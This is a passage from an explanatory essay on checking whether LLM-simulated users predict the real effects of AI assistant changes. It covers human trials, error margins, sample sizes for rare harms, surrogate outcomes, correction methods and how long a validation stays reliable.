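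Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Any validation study should include a simple forecast like this no-change assumption, because a simulator that can't beat it doesn't improve predictions.

After recording the forecasts, the company randomly assigns real patients to the current assistant or a changed one. Two weeks later, staff who don't know which version a patient used ask about the tablets and, with permission, check pharmacy records. The company then compares each change's real effect with its forecast effect, using a margin chosen in advance as the largest forecast error that wouldn't alter the decision.

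Suppose an error of up to 2 percentage points is acceptable. The simulation forecasts that a change will cut the share of patients who stop taking their tablets from 12% to 8%, but among real patients the share falls only to 11%. The forecast drop was 4 points and the real drop was 1, so the error is 3 points. With 1,000 real patients per version, the 95% interval for this error runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. The true error could be above or below 2 points, so the result is unresolved. With 10,000 patients per version, the interval runs from about 2.1 to 3.9 points. All of it is above 2 points, so the trial contradicts the forecast.

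A trial supports a forecast only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Even if the forecast of a fall from 12% to 8% were exactly right, the company would need about 4,700 real patients per version for an 80% chance of showing that it was right. These figures assume enough simulated patients to make their sampling error negligible. Zerhoudi, who uses the same three verdicts in *Wrong Together*, warns against deriving the margin from the width of the interval, because a small, imprecise human study would then be easier for a simulator to match than a large one.

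Some of the changes should have known effects. The company could include a warning that protected patients in an earlier trial, and a longer disclaimer that made no difference. The disclaimer is a hard test because language models often predict effects where people show none. The company should also run two identical copies of the assistant under different labels to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. Lin and colleagues note that their measure of user drift comes out above zero in any limited sample, even when there is no drift.

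Finally, the company repeats the study on a harm it did not use to develop the simulator, such as crash dieting, and on a new version of the underlying model. Otherwise it knows only that the simulator works for tablets and for one generation of assistants.

### What twenty changes can establish

In an invented study, the company tests 20 changes, of which ten turn out to harm real patients and ten do not:

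| | Harmed real patients | Did not harm real patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation raised an alarm | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Simulation raised no alarm | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The simulation caught eight of the ten harmful changes, a sensitivity of 80%. But the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%, so the simulation might catch nearly every harmful change or miss more than half. Its specificity of 90% is similarly uncertain, with an interval of about 55% to almost 100%.

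A study of 20 changes can show that a simulator is better than guessing, but not whether it is good enough to rely on. If the alarms were unrelated to real harm, at least eight of the nine would fall on harmful changes only about three times in 1,000. If the simulator caught 80 of 100 harmful changes, the interval for the share it catches would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

The changes also have to differ from one another. Twenty rewordings of one warning would probably all succeed or fail together, so the intervals would be much too narrow.

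Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial version of this exercise at Amazon, described in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*. They used 40 past A/B tests in which an online shop had shown different designs to different customers. Half the tests measured clicks and half measured subscriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 935 customers, with personas based on anonymised shopping records, and rated the designs. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of the 20 click tests and 16 of the 20 subscription tests. The 95% interval for 15 out of 20 is 51% to 91%.

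Even these results may overstate the simulation's accuracy. Benomar and colleagues started with more than 90 tests and dropped those whose real outcome was ambiguous, which left fewer close calls than a developer would face. They also chose how to question the simulated customers based on results from the same 40 tests. The other three question formats they tried predicted clicks correctly only 40% to 45% of the time. Choosing the format first and then predicting the results of new tests would give a fairer figure.

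### Harms too rare to count

If a harm is rare, even a large trial may contain no cases. If the harm happens independently in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no cases can be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

After 1,000 harmless conversations, the true rate of harm could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful conversations in a million. To lower that upper limit to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 real conversations with no harmful ones. More simulated conversations don't help, because they measure the rate only among simulated users.

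Comparing two versions takes even more data. If a safeguard cuts a harm from ten cases per 100,000 conversations to five, the company needs about 470,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

OpenAI made a similar calculation for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. It had about 700,000 real replies and assumed that an audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. It could therefore expect to find new kinds that occurred in at least three replies per 100,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

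Testers need fewer conversations if they know which ones could lead to harm. Suppose patients are harmed only in the 1% of conversations that mention stopping a medicine. If the company studies 3,000 of these and finds no harm, the rate among them is probably below 0.1%, which puts the overall rate below one in 100,000. Reaching the same limit with conversations of all kinds would take 300,000. But the calculation fails if some people stop their medicine after a conversation about something else, such as dizziness.

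### When testers can't expose people to the harm

A company can't randomly assign suicidal people to an assistant that it expects to treat them worse, but it can sometimes give a new safeguard to a random tenth of users while the rest briefly keep the current version. Nobody gets a worse assistant than before, and the company can compare the safeguard's real benefit with the benefit forecast from simulated users. If the company already has good evidence that the safeguard prevents deaths, however, it should not withhold the safeguard for a study.

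Staged releases of this sort are already common for ordinary product changes. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service assistant in Brazil. Nubank sets a pass mark and runs each proposed change on simulated customers. If the change passes, Nubank tries it on real customers. With an assistant developed this way, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with its predecessor.

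This is good evidence that the new assistant was better but weak evidence that the simulation can tell good changes from bad. Alcobaça and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the simulator, found a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real failure scores across four versions. With only four versions, the margin of error easily includes zero. Nubank's live tests can also reveal bad changes that the simulation passed, but not good changes that it rejected, because no customer used those. Research on the forced swim test has the same gap, since most of the compounds never reached patients. A company could fill this gap by testing a random sample of rejected changes on real customers, as long as the worst likely result is an unhelpful answer.

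Another substitute is the conversations of users who have agreed to share them. OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and temporary chats. People may choose temporary chats because they are ashamed or afraid, so the sample could underrepresent some of the users who matter most. Logs also rarely show what a person did after the conversation. The company could ask some consenting users two weeks later, though people in serious trouble may be less likely to answer.

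Testers could also use past incidents. They would cut off the record of a real conversation before the harm became apparent, hide the outcome, and have the simulator continue the conversation. They would have to do the same with similar conversations that ended well, because otherwise a simulator that always predicted harm would get a perfect score.

If an incident was in the news, the language model may have memorised how it ended. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) checked for a similar problem by giving GPT-4o-mini the first four words of 300 old headlines. Its completions had little in common with the originals, so it probably hadn't memorised them. Testers could run the same check on incident reports, or use only incidents that happened after the model was trained.

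Passing a test on past incidents would show only that a simulator can identify people who are likely to come to harm. To help choose between assistants, it would also have to predict whether a different reply would have changed the outcome. We can't check that against past incidents, because we know only what happened after the reply each person received.

### When a milder outcome is enough

The remaining substitute is a milder outcome, such as a false belief about medicine in place of an injury. Doctors call this kind of stand-in a surrogate endpoint. Lower blood pressure, for example, can stand in for fewer strokes. But surrogates can mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, but people taking the drugs died at a higher rate than people taking a placebo.

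The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a rule for surrogates in the same year, and Persson and colleagues apply it to simulated experiments. The treatment must affect the real outcome only through the surrogate. For two people of the same kind, this means that

P(serious harm | milder outcome, version) = P(serious harm | milder outcome)

In words, once researchers know a person's milder outcome, they can't predict the person's risk of serious harm any better by also learning which version of the assistant the person used.

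Suppose 40% of patients who believe they can safely stop their tablets do stop, and so do 5% of the others. A new version of the assistant cuts the share who hold the belief from 12% to 8%. If the 40% and 5% stay the same, the share who stop falls:

- current version: 0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 5% = 9.2%
- new version: 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 5% = 7.8%

But perhaps the new version also gives the patients who hold the belief a convincing plan for stopping, and 60% of them now follow through. The share who stop is then 0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 5% = 9.4%. Slightly more patients stop their tablets, even though the new version misleads fewer of them. Researchers who measured only beliefs would recommend the new version.

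The link between the milder outcome and the serious one must also be the same in the people studied and the people at risk, a condition that Persson and colleagues call comparability. For example, a false belief about antidepressants could lead a patient to stop taking them, but not a healthy volunteer who takes none. The best support for using a milder outcome would be a set of past changes where researchers measured both outcomes and the effect on the milder one predicted the effect on the serious one. A company could collect such a set for stopping medicines. There is little prospect of one for suicide, so a milder outcome such as hopelessness can give a reason to hold back a change but can't show that the change is safe.

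### Trusting a simulator or correcting it

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Jessica Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of using human data. One is to check a simulator against past studies and, if it does well, trust it on similar questions. Much published work takes this approach. The other is to collect some human data for each new question and use it to correct the simulated results.

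The case for the first approach is that it costs almost nothing once the simulator has passed. The main objection is that small errors can distort a comparison if they are larger for some people or versions than for others. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%. The 95% intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time. A simulator may also have done well on past studies because its training data described them. Of 53 studies in one review, only one tested the model on experiments that could not have been in its training data.

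The second approach uses a formula. To estimate the share of real patients whom one version of the assistant misleads, the company collects outcomes from *n* real patients. It simulates each of them, and also simulates a much larger number of other patients from the same population. The corrected estimate is

R = H − λ × (S₁ − S₂)

H is the share of real patients who were misled, S₁ is the share of their simulated counterparts who were misled, and S₂ is the same share for the larger simulated group. The company chooses λ, the weight given to the simulation, to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulation is useless, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human data.

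Suppose the assistant misled 10% of 500 real patients, 30% of their simulated counterparts and 32% of 10,000 other simulated patients. Both simulated groups are far too gullible, so subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes that error. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the 500 real patients happened to be slightly harder to mislead than average. With λ at 0.5, the corrected estimate is 10% − 0.5 × (30% − 32%) = 11%. The company does the same for the other version and subtracts one estimate from the other to get the effect.

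The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but the real patients must come from the same population as the larger simulated group, or the company must know how to reweight them. The simulator must not have learned from the study's data. The human sample must also be large enough to measure the simulator's error reliably, and Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a sample that large may already answer the question on its own.

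So far, simulated answers have only slightly reduced the number of human answers needed. One team added 100,000 simulated answers about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones and got the precision of at most 11,275 human answers, a gain of about 13%. Another team's gains with social surveys reached 14%.

The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. If ρ is the correlation between real people's outcomes and those of their simulated counterparts, then *n* real people plus unlimited simulated data are only as informative as *n*/(1 − ρ²) real people alone. The best simulated maths students in SimulatorArena had a correlation of 0.36 with real ones for single conversations, which would make 1,000 people as informative as about 1,150. Doubling the effective size of the human sample would take a correlation of 0.71. A simulator can therefore rank assistants well on average but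 do little to reduce the number of real people a study needs.

Persson and colleagues propose learning a correction from past experiments and applying it to new ones. They tested this on 417 old tests of news headlines, in which phrasing a headline as a question reduced clicks. GPT-4o-mini predicted the right direction but only 39% of the real effect. The two best corrections raised this to 62% and 68%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But these corrections were learned from and applied to the same kind of change. Applying them to a new kind requires assuming that the surrogate rule and comparability hold, which past data can sometimes disprove but never confirm.

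### Disagreement as a warning sign

A company with too few volunteers to check every forecast could start with the forecasts on which several simulators disagree. Zerhoudi tested this idea in *Wrong Together* (November 2026), using the six models and 12 countries described earlier. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was off by more than 10 percentage points, allowing for sampling error.

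Disagreement among the simulators predicted well which estimated differences between countries were invalid. The AUC was 0.87, which means the simulators disagreed more about a randomly chosen invalid estimate than about a randomly chosen valid one 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For estimates about a single country, the AUC was only 0.71.

The weaker result arises because all six simulators shared 58% of the error variance, and shared error creates no disagreement. If every simulator overestimates support for a policy by 20 points, their estimates still agree. Comparing two countries cancels much of the shared error, so disagreement between simulators can reveal a larger share of the remaining error.

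Zerhoudi then calculated what would happen if researchers sent the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement for human assessment. Among the comparisons with a clear verdict, the invalid share would fall from 63.7% to 54.8%. The procedure therefore helps researchers decide what to check first, but it doesn't show that the comparisons they keep are valid. About a quarter of those were valid, a quarter were invalid, and the other half had no clear verdict because the samples were too small.

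Zerhoudi used human data from seven countries to lower the error that the simulators shared in five others. Subtracting each question's typical error in the seven countries from the estimates for the other five reduced the estimates' average error from 19.4 points to 12.9. The correction moved all the simulators' estimates equally, so the disagreement between them did not change.

The survey answers predate the study, so these results are not true forecasts. Zerhoudi also tried a set of persuasive conversations in which people could donate money. All the simulators exaggerated people's engagement so uniformly that Zerhoudi could not test whether disagreement among them predicted errors. A safety tester could face the same problem if every simulated user is too cooperative.

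### Harms that take months

Emotional dependence or a loss of skill may develop over months, and a two-week trial would miss it. The longest controlled trial that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted 12 weeks. Most simulators cover only a few sessions, and their scenarios tend to become unrealistic over longer periods.

Timing makes long-term use harder to simulate. Mitchell and colleagues note that a person who raises signs of mental-health trouble ten times in one conversation may just be curious, while the same ten mentions spread over weekly sessions may indicate a serious problem. The two transcripts can be equally long, and language models are poor at keeping track of elapsed time. Over several months, a real user may also lose a job, recover from an illness or start using the assistant for something else, and the simulator has to generate these changes itself.

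To test long-term forecasts, a company could leave a random group of users on the old version for six months and record separate forecasts for one, three and six months. If the one-month forecast is badly wrong, the company has little reason to trust the later ones.

Dropout makes the later results hard to interpret. If 10% of the remaining participants leave each month, 53% are left after six months. Suppose 4% of those who stayed have become dependent on the assistant. The figure for everyone who started is about 2% if nobody who left became dependent, and 49% if everybody who left did. The truth is probably much nearer the lower figure, but researchers can't establish that unless they trace some of the people who left.

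A company may prefer to measure a short-term outcome, such as sadness at ending a conversation, and treat it as a sign of later dependence. Persson and colleagues point out that the simulation then has to predict the short-term outcome, and the short-term outcome has to predict the long-term one. If each prediction gets the direction of an effect right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the two together get it right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two errors that cancel).

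### How long a validation lasts

A company may replace an assistant before a six-month study of it ends. OpenAI's forecasting study covers four successive models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. A validation based on the first model would have been out of date before researchers could follow users for a year.

Keeping the same model doesn't guarantee that a validation still holds. OpenAI found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than it did from one model to the next. Changes in the system prompt or in what people asked may explain some of this variation, and either could make an old forecast wrong.

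Old data still have some predictive value. When OpenAI's researchers based their forecasts on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts still identified which of two models would misbehave more. WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's, so the age of the data accounts for only part of the difference in accuracy.

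No study seems to have measured how long a validation of simulated users stays reliable, so a fixed period such as a year would be arbitrary. It makes more sense to repeat the check when something relevant changes, such as the model behind the simulator, the group of users, the kind of harm, or a feature like memory that affects how people use the assistant. Changing the simulator's model alone moved a shopping assistant's score by nine points. The company can easily retest the simulator on past changes whose real effects it knows, but a newer model may have been trained on the published results, and predicting past effects correctly doesn't guarantee that the simulator will predict the effects of new changes.

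For an unfamiliar change, the company needs at least a small trial with real people. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing its size by adding the cost of the trial to the expected cost of a wrong release. Suppose a trial with 2,000 people costs £5 per participant, or £10,000 in total, and releasing a harmful change to a million users would cost an average of £2 per user, or £2 million. The trial then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a wrong release by more than half a percentage point. That expense is almost certainly justified for an assistant that remembers a patient's earlier complaints, but it might not be for a reworded greeting.
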